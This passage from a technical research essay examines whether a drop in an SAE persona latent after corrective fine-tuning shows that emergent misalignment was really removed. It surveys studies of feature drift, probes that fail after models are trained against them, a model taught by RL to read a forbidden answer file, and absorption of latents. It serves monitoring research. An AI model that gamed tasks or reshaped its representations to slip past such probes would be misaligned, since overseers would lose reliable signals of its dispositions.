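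In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) ran a more systematic test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They trained TopK SAEs with 100 active latents on the base models, then measured FVU for the base model on pretraining text, the base model on chat conversations, and the chat model on the same kind of conversations. Switching from pretraining text to conversations raised FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2% to 3%, so most of the loss of fit came from the change of text. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pretraining data.

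They do not specify whether these percentages are absolute or relative. If FVU starts at 0.20, a rise of 8 percentage points takes it to 0.28, but a relative rise of 8% takes it only to 0.216. The finding that the text matters more than the model holds either way.

The base and chat models could activate different latents even when the dictionary fit both well. Galichin and colleagues ran both models on identical tokens and selected the 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, where the two activation vectors had a cosine similarity below 0.9. For each selected token, they divided the number of latents active in both models by the number active in at least one, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. If each model had 100 active latents, the two would share about 18 to 67. The researchers call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing latents are active and requires few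 new ones.

The ratio comes from tokens chosen because the models disagreed on them, so overlap on ordinary tokens is probably higher. It also counts a latent that barely qualifies the same as the strongest one. Li's results suggest that some of the turnover is weak latents replacing one another, which an overlap ratio cannot distinguish from real drift.

Galichin and colleagues have better evidence that part of the drift is real. Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends heavily on a single direction, which can be estimated as the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 latents whose activation increased most on harmful requests, once using the chat model and once using the base model. Only five latents were in both sets. They combined the decoder directions in each set to approximate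 the refusal direction, then removed the result from the chat model's activations. The share of safe answers to harmful requests dropped from 100% to about 10% with the chat model's latents, but only to about 70% with the base model's. The two models read differently formatted prompts, which may explain some of the difference between the sets, but the chat model's latents clearly affected its behaviour.

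The fit also depends on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It tested two SAEs on the instruction-tuned model, one trained on that model and one trained on the base model. The two were nearly interchangeable at five of the six layers tested. At the deepest, layer 27, replacing the real activations with the base SAE's reconstruction harmed the model's predictions much more than using the other SAE's reconstruction, especially on answers the model had written itself.

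Their measure of explained variance divides the error by the squared length of the activations without subtracting the mean, so it makes the fit look better than FVU does. With the constant part from the earlier example, an error equal to 10% of the variance would count as 1%. This is a reason to give more weight to the effect on predictions.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 2B, which they retrained over five generations, each on text written by the previous one. A frozen SAE fitted about as well as before at layer 5, somewhat worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19. OpenAI's SAE covers GPT-4o's middle layer, so these results are mildly reassuring about latent #10, but less so about monitoring a persona near the output.

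### A direction that overall fit can miss

Even an excellent FVU can hide the loss of the one direction that matters. For a direction $u$ of unit length, define

$$\text{FVU}_u = \frac{\sum_t \big(u \cdot (x_t - \hat{x}_t)\big)^2}{\sum_t \big(u \cdot (x_t - \bar{x})\big)^2}.$$

This is the share of the variance along $u$ that the reconstruction misses. If we split the activation space into perpendicular directions, the overall FVU is the average of the FVUs along each direction, weighted by that direction's share of the total variance.

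Suppose the persona direction carries 0.5% of the variance and the SAE originally reconstructed it perfectly. If the SAE then loses it completely, $\text{FVU}_u$ rises from 0 to 1, but the overall FVU rises by only 0.005, for example from 0.100 to 0.105. Galichin and colleagues found an increase of 2% to 3% between base and chat models. If they meant percentage points, the complete loss of four to six such directions could account for it. If they meant a relative increase from an FVU of 0.20, the loss of about one direction could still account for it.

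Overall fit can also remain high while far fewer latents activate. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied Google's SAE to Gemma 3 1B after pruning, which sets a share of a model's weights to zero. With the smallest half of the weights removed, FVU rose from 0.011 to 0.077, so the SAE still captured more than 92% of the variance. But the average number of active latents per token fell from 11.4 to 4.5, even though nobody had trained the model to drop any concept. A gentler pruning method that removed as many weights left the count at 11.0, so the drop depended on how the weights changed and not just on how many did. A TopK SAE would hide such a drop because it normally activates a fixed number of latents.

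An SAE trained on a base model can lose part of the chat model's refusal direction. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) took base-model SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and trained copies of them further on chat conversations. The base SAE reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction with a cosine of 0.86, and the chat-tuned version with 0.98. These cosines mean that about 26% of the squared length of the base SAE's reconstruction was perpendicular to the refusal direction, compared with 4% after chat tuning.

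A common measure of fit barely showed the problem. It compares the model's prediction loss with the SAE's reconstruction in place to its loss with the activations set to zero. By this measure, the base SAE recovered 98% to 99% of the model's performance on its own answers. But setting a whole layer to zero harms prediction so much that almost any reconstruction scores well by comparison. The loss itself rose from 0.299 to between 0.424 and 0.478 with the base SAE, an increase of 42% to 60%, compared with 7% to 12% with the chat-tuned SAE.

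This case may overstate the risk for persona latents. Refusal develops during chat training, so a dictionary trained on a base model has little opportunity to learn it, whereas latent #10 was already strongly active on pretraining text. The choice of training text may also matter more than the choice of model. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 report, found that SAEs trained on web text failed to capture the refusal direction in a small Qwen chat model, even though they were trained on that model's own activations. Training the SAEs on chat data solved the problem.

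This kind of gap in fit exists before any harmful fine-tuning. If the SAE captures the persona equally poorly in the original, misaligned and corrected models, the readings are less sensitive, but the poor fit alone won't make the latent's activation fall from one model to the next. The activation can falsely appear to fall only if the fit changes between the models being compared, or if a score near the threshold drops below it.

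### Checking the fit on the evaluation text

FVU depends heavily on the text, so a published value for another corpus is of little use. The tester should compute FVU for all three models on the same tokens used to average the latent. Values of 0.12, 0.12 and 0.13 would indicate a stable overall fit, while 0.12, 0.13 and 0.25 would give reason to distrust the corrected model's latents. Tokens at the start of a text need separate treatment because their activations can be large enough to dominate the sum. Yeo and colleagues left out the opening token for this reason.

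The next step is to compute $\text{FVU}_u$ for the persona latent's decoder direction, which will show a loss hidden in the overall figure. This works best on text that contains the persona, such as the misaligned model's answers, because activations on bland text may have almost no variance along that direction to reconstruct.

The most direct check is the raw projection, which bypasses the encoder. Recording the latent's score before TopK or the threshold as well makes it possible to locate the step at which a fall occurs:

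| Raw projection | Score before selection | Latent's activation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | Falls | The score was close to the cut, or other latents raised it |
| Steady | Falls | Falls | The encoder responds to other changes in the activations |
| Falls | Falls | Falls in proportion | The component along this direction has shrunk |
| Falls slightly | Falls slightly | Falls to zero | A small real change crossed the threshold |

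The four-token example belongs in the last row. The tester should also rescale each model's activations by their average size, as Galichin and colleagues did when comparing base and chat models, to avoid mistaking a change in the activations' length for a change in their content.

The raw projection can also fall when the persona has not changed. An SAE with 2.1 million decoder directions has far more directions than the activation space has dimensions, so some must overlap. If an unrelated latent with an activation of 5.0 has a decoder direction whose cosine with the persona direction is 0.1, it adds 0.5 to the raw projection. If corrective fine-tuning silences that latent, the projection falls by 0.5 with no change in the persona. An encoder can learn to discount such overlap, which is one reason to use an SAE. Both measures can be wrong, but in different ways, so a fall in both is harder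 to blame on the encoder. Both still track only one direction, and the model may have begun to represent the persona along another.

Retraining the SAE on the corrected model only partly solves the problem. Gupte and colleagues continued to train their SAEs on each new generation of the model, which almost completely restored reconstruction quality. In Pythia-160M, however, classifiers limited to the best one or few latents still performed worse than in the comparison models, while classifiers that used all the latents did about as well. The information remained but had spread over more latents. Gemma 2 2B showed no such consistent loss. A retrained SAE can therefore fit well even if latent #10 no longer represents what it did before. Training a single dictionary on both models avoids this problem, but it can make latents seem to disappear for other reasons.

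### How far would the latent have fallen anyway?

None of these measures has a natural cutoff for too much change. To interpret a 60% fall, the tester needs to know how far latents fall when no one is removing a disposition.

The tester can compare the persona latent with others in the same dictionary. For example, they could randomly draw 1,000 latents that were about as active as the persona latent in the misaligned model, and on a similar share of tokens, then measure how each changes in the corrected model. If 300 of them fall by 60% or more, the persona latent's fall is unremarkable. If only five do, general misfit is a poor explanation. The latents should be matched on activity because weak ones are closer to the activation cutoff and disappear more easily.

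Random latents are still too lenient a comparison. The OpenAI team singled out latent #10 partly because its activation had increased so much during harmful fine-tuning. Some of the increase in latents selected this way is due to chance, so they tend to drop back at the next measurement. A stricter comparison uses latents that increased just as much but do not steer the model towards misalignment. There should be plenty, since most of the shifted latents that Vetter and colleagues tested could not induce it. If those latents fall as far as the persona latent, its fall isn't specific to the persona. Corrective training may have reversed the harmful fine-tuning as a whole, or the SAE may fit worse overall. The FVU and raw projections can help distinguish these explanations.

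The other source is a second fine-tuning run, equally long and with the same settings, on data unrelated to the disposition. Gupte and colleagues used a similar control. For each model they trained on machine-written text, they trained another from the same starting point on fresh human text, with the same number of tokens and training steps. They counted only the difference between the two as an effect of the machine-written text. In Pythia-160M, the human text alone raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 23.2 to about 30. With only a before-and-after comparison, they would have wrongly attributed that rise to the machine-written text. However, they trained only one model of each kind, so their error bars leave out the variation between training runs. A test of a persona latent would need several runs to show how much the fall varies.

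If the benign run starts from the misaligned model, the benign data may itself repair the model, as generic chat examples partly did in *Correct, Don't Delete*. Subtracting the resulting fall in the latent would then hide a real improvement. If the run starts from the original model, there is no harmful disposition to repair, but the latent is already so low on ordinary text that it has little room to fall. The tester can get around this by having the original model read villainous text, on which the latent is high, before and after the benign run. Suppose that the latent falls by 10% to 20% over five such runs, and by 70% on the same text between the misaligned and corrected models. The drift that any fine-tuning causes would then not explain most of the 70% fall. If the benign runs instead lower the latent by 50% to 75%, drift could explain most or all of it.

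These comparisons should record increases too, since misfit can also raise a latent's activation. In the four-token example, a 12% rise in the projection, from 0.85 to 0.95, takes the latent from zero to 0.95. Under TopK, a latent can become active because its competitors have weakened. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* also reports that the number of active latents in Gemma 2 2B rose from 89.4 to 93.1 per token after gentle pruning. A latent that stays above its original level after repair therefore doesn't prove that a disposition survived either. In the GPT-4o model repaired with health advice, latent #10 stayed elevated. A real remnant of the disposition is the more plausible explanation, because the repair was very short and the model's code also showed traces of the harmful training, but misfit could in principle explain it too.

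## When the persona is carried along other directions

Training can change the direction that carries the persona without weakening the persona. This change, known as re-encoding, can lower both the latent's activation and the raw projection.

Suppose that villainous text adds a component of length 2 to the misaligned model's activation vector, exactly along the latent's decoder direction. If later training rotates this component by 60 degrees and leaves its length alone, its projection onto the old direction is

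$$2\cos 60^\circ = 1.0.$$

The reading has halved, although the signal is intact. After a 90-degree turn, the reading would be zero.

A component that shrank from 2 to 1 without turning would also give a reading of 1.0. To distinguish the two cases, a tester can run the corrected model on villainous and on harmless text, average the activation vectors for each, and subtract one average from the other. This difference of means has length 2 after the rotation and length 1 after the shrinkage. The angle between this difference and the old direction can also mislead on its own. If the old component stays at 2 and training adds a perpendicular component of 2.4, the difference of means turns by 50 degrees, but the reading along the old direction is still 2.

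### How training rebuilds blocked information

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, explain re-encoding with a two-layer linear network. Its input $x$ contains some useful features and one unwanted feature, $x_u$. An encoder matrix $W$ turns the input into an activation vector. A fixed projection $P$ then deletes the directions that carried $x_u$ when the experimenter intervened, and a linear head $w$ computes the output from what is left:

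$$\hat{y} = w^\top P W x.$$

Deleting a direction is the limiting case of penalising it very strongly. Training then continues with $P$ in place. Let $W_u$ be the encoder's column for the unwanted feature, and let $\delta$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, which for squared error is proportional to the prediction error. Gradient descent changes the column at the rate

$$\dot{W}_u = -(Pw)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u].$$

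The vector $Pw$ is the part of the head that survives the projection, so the feature grows back along a direction that the head already uses. The expectation measures how strongly the remaining error correlates with the missing feature. Just after the deletion, it equals $-\beta_u$, where $\beta_u$ is the feature's coefficient in the best linear predictor of the target. Regrowth therefore begins at once if the feature helps with the task, but nothing drives it if $\beta_u$ is zero.

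For example, suppose $\beta_u$ is 0.5, the surviving head has length 1 and stays fixed, and the features are uncorrelated with variance 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step restores a coefficient of 0.05, and each later step closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After 22 steps the network has regained 90% of its use of the feature, while a monitor on the deleted direction still reads zero.

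This can happen without the model trying to hide anything, because the gradient only follows whatever route still lowers the loss. For that reason, Fel and colleagues call the result circumvention rather than "obfuscation". They saw the same effect in DINOv2, an image model, when they trained it to tell land birds from water birds on pictures whose backgrounds revealed the answer. Without a penalty, the direction that encoded the background barely moved. When they penalised the model's reliance on that direction, the background information moved to a different direction.

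### Five levels of monitoring

When a detector stops working, the information may have disappeared or only moved. Fel and colleagues distinguish these possibilities with five levels of monitoring. Most levels use a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

| Level | Detector | What success shows |
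|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original linear probe, unchanged | The old direction still carries the information |
| 2 | A linear probe refitted at the same layer | The information is there, possibly along a new direction |
| 3 | A nonlinear probe refitted at the same layer | The information is there, possibly in a form that no linear probe can read |
| 4 | A probe at another layer of the same model | The information is present elsewhere in the network |
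| 5 | A different model that reads the input or output | The text contains the evidence, whatever the first model represents |

A persona latent in a frozen SAE belongs at level 1. A fall in its activation is a failure at that level, and levels 2 to 4 remain untested.

### What happens when training uses the probe

Fel and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight language model, on a number puzzle called Countdown. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, which was stored in a file the prompt forbade it to read. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions taught the model to open the file nearly every time. The researchers then penalised the model based on the output of a layer-19 linear detector of forbidden file access.

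They applied the penalty in two ways. In some runs the detector's score only changed the reward, so training directly changed how likely the model was to take different actions. In other runs gradients also flowed through the score, so training could lower it by changing the activations the model computes for the same text. Both versions nearly eliminated the cheating but had different effects on the original probe. The table also covers an experiment in which the researchers trained two chat models to stop giving harmful answers.

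| Task and training | Original probe before | Original probe after | Refitted linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, score used only as a reward | 0.98 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Countdown, gradients through the score | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Harmfulness, gradients through the probe, 50 updates | 0.87 | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, the same on Mistral-7B, 400 updates | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |

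The Countdown figures are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on forbidden and permitted actions. The harmfulness figures are AUROCs. Chance is 0.5 for both. An AUROC of 0.30 means that in 70% of pairs of one harmful and one safe answer, the old probe scored the harmful answer lower. Relying on it would have been worse than guessing, even though a new linear probe could separate the answers almost as well as before training.

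The harmfulness runs used one random seed each, but another comparison supports the explanation. Fel and colleagues began with a penalty that affected the model only through the text it generated. When they added a term that passed gradients through the original probe, that probe's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama.

The misbehaviour had gone in the Countdown runs, so a failed probe left none undetected. Libon and colleagues (2026) found a more worrying combination in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They used probes to train the same two chat models. One had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the other had been edited so that it no longer refused them. At each step the model wrote answers, a probe scored its activations, and gradient descent pushed them towards the harmless side of the probe's boundary.

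When the probe was frozen, its loss fell to zero, but the models continued to comply with harmful requests. Their score on StrongREJECT, which rates harmful compliance from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40 in every such run. Fel and colleagues measured about 0.7 for the untrained models in the same setting, so harmful compliance had fallen, but by far less than a loss of zero would suggest. Libon and colleagues fitted new probes, which could still detect harmfulness.

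They attribute the frozen probe's failure to activations moving across its fixed boundary, which can happen without a rotation. Suppose harmful text scores 3, harmless text scores 1, and the boundary is at 2. If training lowers every score by 2, all the text falls on the harmless side, but harmful text still scores 2 higher than harmless text. For a persona latent, the corresponding check is whether its activation or projection fell by the same amount on villainous and harmless text.

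When Libon and colleagues instead kept updating the probe on the changing model's activations, harmful compliance fell substantially, but one model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a recipe for a "bomb dish", and many other responses were disrupted text. In a separate experiment with deception probes, the honesty of Qwen3-14B under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, and its answers stayed coherent. In both experiments, probes fitted from scratch after training worked about as well as on the original models, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty.

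### When to expect re-encoding

In the two-layer model, re-encoding happens only when the objective blocks or penalises one direction while the task still rewards keeping the information. Ordinary corrective fine-tuning meets neither condition, because its loss has no term for the persona latent and the steering tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that training on good answers does not reward the persona.

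For the closest comparisons in their experiments, Fel and colleagues trained the two chat models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and with RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own best-ranked answers. Neither method used the probe, and a separate judge model rated the text. In Mistral, DPO cut the harmfulness score from 0.70 to 0.25 and RAFT cut it to 0.27. In both models, the original probe had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.87 after training, compared with 0.87 before. These methods also changed the behaviour considerably but left the old direction usable.

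A direction can turn a long way without making the original probe fail. When Fel and colleagues trained Mistral with a reward computed from a frozen copy of the original model, the difference of means between harmful and safe answers turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe still had an AUROC of 0.84. A probe's score depends only on the component along its weights, so a new component at right angles to them turns the difference of means without affecting the score.

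Ordinary post-training also rotates directions. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to eight models derived from them. Four were the developers' chat versions, and four were reasoning models that DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base models on 800,000 examples. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. In the reasoning models, directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts.

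But a stable AUROC does not guarantee a stable average. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank, so if every score shrinks by a fifth, a latent's average falls by a fifth but AUROC stays the same. If a component keeps its length, rotations of 17 to 35 degrees reduce its projection by 4% to 18%, while a 60% fall would require a rotation of about 66 degrees. Rotation of the size Tsatsos measured could therefore explain a small part of such a fall, and those successors had gone through far more training than a typical corrective run.

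Some evidence suggests that directions remain usable after harmful fine-tuning too. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that probes for harmful behaviour, trained on one fine-tuned model and tested on another, beat chance for all 30 ordered pairs of models. However, a probe can lose much of its accuracy and still beat chance.

In one small experiment, however, training new probes did not help. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained Gemma-3-1B with DPO to write less toxic replies. When a text classifier chose the preferred answers, existing probes ended with an AUROC of 0.866 and newly trained ones with 0.770. When probes chose the answers, both kinds stayed between 0.926 and 0.994. Text-based training can evidently degrade probes, but a move to another linear direction is a poor explanation, because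 the new probes should then have done better. Only 11% of replies were still toxic, so the new probes may have had too few toxic examples to learn from. The experiment used one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe its results as noisy.

The worry is strongest when a developer has used the persona latent as a training signal. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) came close to this in *BLOCK-EM*, where they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice while penalising changes in 20 SAE latents that could steer the model into and out of misalignment. The penalty grew with the square of how far each latent moved from its value in the original model in the direction associated with misalignment. After one pass through the data, the strongest penalty reduced misaligned answers from 40% to 2.8%, although 12% of answers became incoherent. A milder penalty cut misalignment by 93% on average across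 six kinds of harmful data, with little incoherence.

With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the cause. The SAE still reconstructed the layer-20 activations well, which makes a failure of the SAE a less likely explanation. Misalignment also returned when they froze all later layers, so its return did not depend on changes there. It disappeared when they replaced the layer-20 activations during generation with those of the original model, so the signal must have been present at layer 20. A new search found other latents in that layer that could steer the model, and adding these to the penalty kept misalignment lower when they repeated the experiment.

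The bad advice continued to reward misalignment throughout training, as the two-layer model requires. Low activations in the 20 original latents would have been weak evidence about the trained model's disposition, because training was suppressing those latents.

Choosing among models can create weaker pressure even without a penalty in the loss. If a developer trains 20 corrected models and keeps the one with the lowest persona reading, the choice favours both models that have improved and models whose persona the latent fails to detect. A tester should find out whether the latent influenced the loss, the reward, the selection of data or the choice of the final model.

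### The same insecure code, two methods of fine-tuning

The sign of a persona reading can also depend on the fine-tuning method. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code from the original emergent-misalignment experiments. They compared full fine-tuning, which updates every weight, with LoRA, which trains only a small addition to the weights. The addition's rank limits how complex it can be.

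The persona direction was the difference between the mean activations for misaligned and aligned answers. Each fine-tuning run was scored by the cosine between this direction and the change the run caused in the model's activations. A positive cosine means that the run moved the model towards the persona.

| Fine-tuning on insecure code | Cosine with the persona direction | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
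| LoRA, rank 1 | +0.17 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | +0.11 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | +0.05 | 1.3% |
| Full fine-tuning | −0.10 | 0.3% |

The LoRA rates come from a comparison of ranks. In the main comparison between methods, rank 32 gave 3.4%.

The last column shows that the fully fine-tuned model was hardly misaligned at all, so the cosines are not evidence that full fine-tuning made the model misaligned without using the persona direction. The model's low reading was correct about broad misbehaviour. The negative cosine also wasn't specific to insecure code. Across four training runs, full fine-tuning averaged −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code.

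The model had still learned something harmful. During full fine-tuning, its rate of insecure code rose from 3.1% early on to about 11% at the end. So a persona reading below the original model's is compatible with a new, narrow disposition. If a developer uses full fine-tuning to repair a model that became misaligned through LoRA, part of the fall in the persona reading may come from the change of method. The developer could estimate how much by doing a benign run of full fine-tuning.

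Different harmful data can also produce personas along partly different directions. After full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, 21.4% of a model's answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own persona direction from its activations cut that rate to 9.8%, but removing the direction estimated from insecure code did not produce such a reduction. After Drake and Eberstadt rescaled the activations so that all directions varied equally, the medical and code directions had a cosine of only 0.27. Code directions from separate training runs had cosines of 0.75 to 0.84 with each other, so chance differences between runs do not explain the low cosine between medical and code.

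In those rescaled coordinates, a medical persona of length 2 would have a projection of 0.54 on the code direction. Personas can overlap much more in raw activations. The financial-advice and extreme-sports personas had a cosine of 0.57 before rescaling and 0.04 after, which suggests that most of the raw overlap comes from directions in which all activations vary. In GPT-4o, latent #10 became more active after training on many kinds of bad advice, so some personas do share a usable component. But a latent chosen using one kind of harmful data may be a weak measure of a persona that another kind produced.

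Blocking a persona direction during harmful training also had opposite effects on different data. When Drake and Eberstadt removed it during LoRA training on insecure code, 2.0% of coherent prose answers were misaligned, compared with 5.1% when they removed a random direction. When they steered a 7B model away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the finished model's misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%, whereas random directions gave 15% to 19%. They suggest that a model can learn insecure code without the persona, but that training on bad medical advice compensates for the steering by strengthening the persona. This fits the idea that whether blocked information returns depends on what the data reward.

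### Controls for a refitted probe

If a tester suspects re-encoding, the natural next step is to refit a linear probe on the corrected model. But a refitted probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so its score needs several controls.

The tester should score the probe on examples held out from training. Activation vectors often have thousands of entries, and a linear classifier with 5,120 inputs can usually separate 400 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. The held-out examples should also differ in kind from the training examples. Tsatsos paired safe prompts with unsafe ones that used the same alarming words, such as questions about killing a computer process and killing a person, and tested each probe only on types of pairs that were absent from its training data.

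Shuffling the labels shows how well the whole procedure performs when there is nothing to find. If a probe trained with shuffled labels gets an AUROC of 0.70 on held-out data, the split is leaking information, and a score of 0.80 with the real labels is unimpressive. Drake and Eberstadt ran this control on a classifier for their persona direction. The classifier scored about 0.89 with real labels and performed at chance with shuffled ones.

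A classifier that uses only the text is another useful baseline. On the paired prompts, Tsatsos's probes scored 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier scored 0.728. On prompts from other sources, the probes scored 0.669 to 0.840 and the text-only classifier scored 0.640. On those prompts, the probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. A probe for a villainous persona could similarly respond to villainous vocabulary.

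### Information that a linear probe cannot read

Even a well-controlled linear probe can miss information the model stores in a nonlinear form. Suppose a persona feature $u$ and an unrelated feature $c$ are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and the activation contains only $c$ and the product $uc$. The product averages zero whether $u$ is +1 or −1, so no linear probe can recover the persona. A nonlinear probe can recover $u$ by multiplying $uc$ by $c$, since $c^2 = 1$.

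Fel and colleagues found an approximate version of this code in a small network when they repeatedly deleted the direction that a linear probe would use. A linear probe then explained at most 1.4% of the variance in the unwanted feature, while a nonlinear one explained 99%. They saw a similar result in DINOv2 after removing linear information about the background at one layer. A refitted linear probe scored 0.59 at that layer and a nonlinear one scored above 0.98, but linear probes worked again within the next two layers.

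Ordinary repair seems unlikely to cause this, because it does not repeatedly delete linear information. Even in the language models that Fel and colleagues trained through a harmfulness probe, nonlinear probes improved on refitted linear ones by only 0.02 to 0.04, and the improvement was similar in models trained without a harm penalty. Checking a later layer or fitting a nonlinear probe is still worthwhile if the latent served as a training signal. The shuffled-label control matters more for flexible probes, because they can fit more complicated chance patterns in the data.

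### Recognising bad conduct and being disposed to it

Even if a refitted probe passes all these controls and separates villainous from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.95, this may show only that the corrected model recognises villainy. A model has to recognise a harmful request to refuse it, so a good model should often pass the same test.

In the Countdown experiment, the trained models could represent cheating very well even though they were hardly disposed to cheat. They had almost stopped opening the forbidden file, and in a similar chess task they cheated in at most 0.4% of episodes. When Fel and colleagues tested their refitted probes on transcripts that the model had produced before training, the probes still identified forbidden actions with 97% to 98% accuracy.

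Drake and Eberstadt found a comparable gap in a base model, the one that gave the score of 0.89. When they steered it along the persona direction, its text mostly became incoherent rather than coherently misaligned. Researchers studying deception need the same distinction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) studies models instructed to answer truthfully or falsely. Earlier work had found that linear probes could predict the model's answer in this setting. A probe can succeed there on a model that deceives only because the prompt tells it to.

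The original model is therefore the essential baseline. If the refitted probe scores 0.95 on both the original and the corrected model, its score does not distinguish them. The result helps explain a fall in the old latent, because it shows that the information is still present along some direction, but a model that never had the disposition would give the same result.

A tester can learn more about the disposition by measuring where neutral text lies between harmless and villainous text in the original, misaligned and corrected models. For each model, the tester fits a direction that separates harmless from villainous text, then rescales the scores so that harmless text averages 0 and villainous text averages 1. The tester then scores the same neutral passages in all three models. Suppose the passages average 0.1 in the original model, 0.5 in the misaligned model and 0.4 in the corrected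 one. The persona would then still be partly active in the corrected model on text that does not call for it, even if the old latent had returned to normal.

The misaligned model's score shows whether the measure is sensitive enough to be useful. If neutral text also averaged 0.1 in that model, a score of 0.1 in the corrected model would not be reassuring. Even a clear difference between the two models would only be a correlation until steering tests showed that the new direction affects behaviour.

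## When other latents take over from the one being watched

A persona latent can also become less active because other latents in the dictionary now represent the same part of the model's activations. The persona may still lie along its old direction, and the SAE may still reconstruct the activations perfectly, even though it now divides them differently among its latents.

### Splitting and absorption

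Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues studied this problem in *A is for Absorption* (2024) using a task with clear right answers, naming the first letter of a word. They trained a linear probe for each letter, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, and checked whether the matching SAE latent was active whenever a word started with that letter.

Some letters were split across several narrower latents. One SAE had a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". Splitting is fairly harmless if the tester knows about it, because the two latents are easy to find and together cover the letter.

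Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent stays inactive in some cases it should cover because a narrower latent's decoder direction already includes the general concept. In one SAE, latent 6510 seemed to detect words starting with S and was active on most of them, but not on "short". Latent 1085, which detects the word "short", was active instead. Its cosine with the probe for S was only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction.

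Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that component. Setting latent 1085 to zero strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. When they first removed the part of the latent along the probe's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. The information that "short" starts with S was therefore in the latent for "short".

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their count is conservative because it includes only cases where the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates. Most of their SAEs had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. The GPT-4o SAE has 2.1 million, so absorption is a reasonable worry there, although their tests used first letters, which are very different from personas.

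### Why a sparsity penalty rewards absorption

The cause is the pressure on an SAE to use as little activation as possible. Chanin and colleagues prove this for two perpendicular features of length 1, a parent $f_1$ and a child $f_2$ that occurs only together with the parent. "Starts with S" is a parent of "short" in this sense. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

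Here $e_1$ and $e_2$ are the encoder rows of the two latents, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their decoder directions. When only the parent is present, the latents' activations are 1 and 0. When both features are present, the activations are $1-\delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, so the reconstruction error gives training no reason to prefer one value to another. The sparsity penalty does, because it grows with the sum of the activations. If the parent occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$ and both occur with probability $p_{11}$, the expected sum is

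$$p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}.$$

This is smallest at $\delta = 1$, where the general latent is inactive whenever the narrow one is active. The proof lets $d_2$ grow longer as $\delta$ increases, whereas many SAEs keep decoder directions at length 1. The conclusion still holds under that restriction, because after rescaling the pair's activations sum to $1-\delta+\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to about 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

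A TopK SAE, such as OpenAI's, has no such penalty, but it has a similar incentive, because representing both features with one latent frees one of the $k$ places for something else. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

Absorption is often partial. In an artificial dataset where the parent's strength varied, the general latent activated at 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and at 0.22 when the child occurred with it. When the parent's strength dropped to 0.75 with the child present, the general latent did not activate.

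### An 80% fall with the persona unchanged

A two-dimensional example shows what this can do to a persona reading. Let the first coordinate of the activation be the strength of a villainous persona and the second the strength of sarcasm. The dictionary has a general villain latent, which the tester is watching, and a narrower latent for sarcastic villains:

| Latent | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
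| General | (1, −4/3) | (1, 0) |
| Narrow | (0, 5/3) | (0.8, 0.6) |

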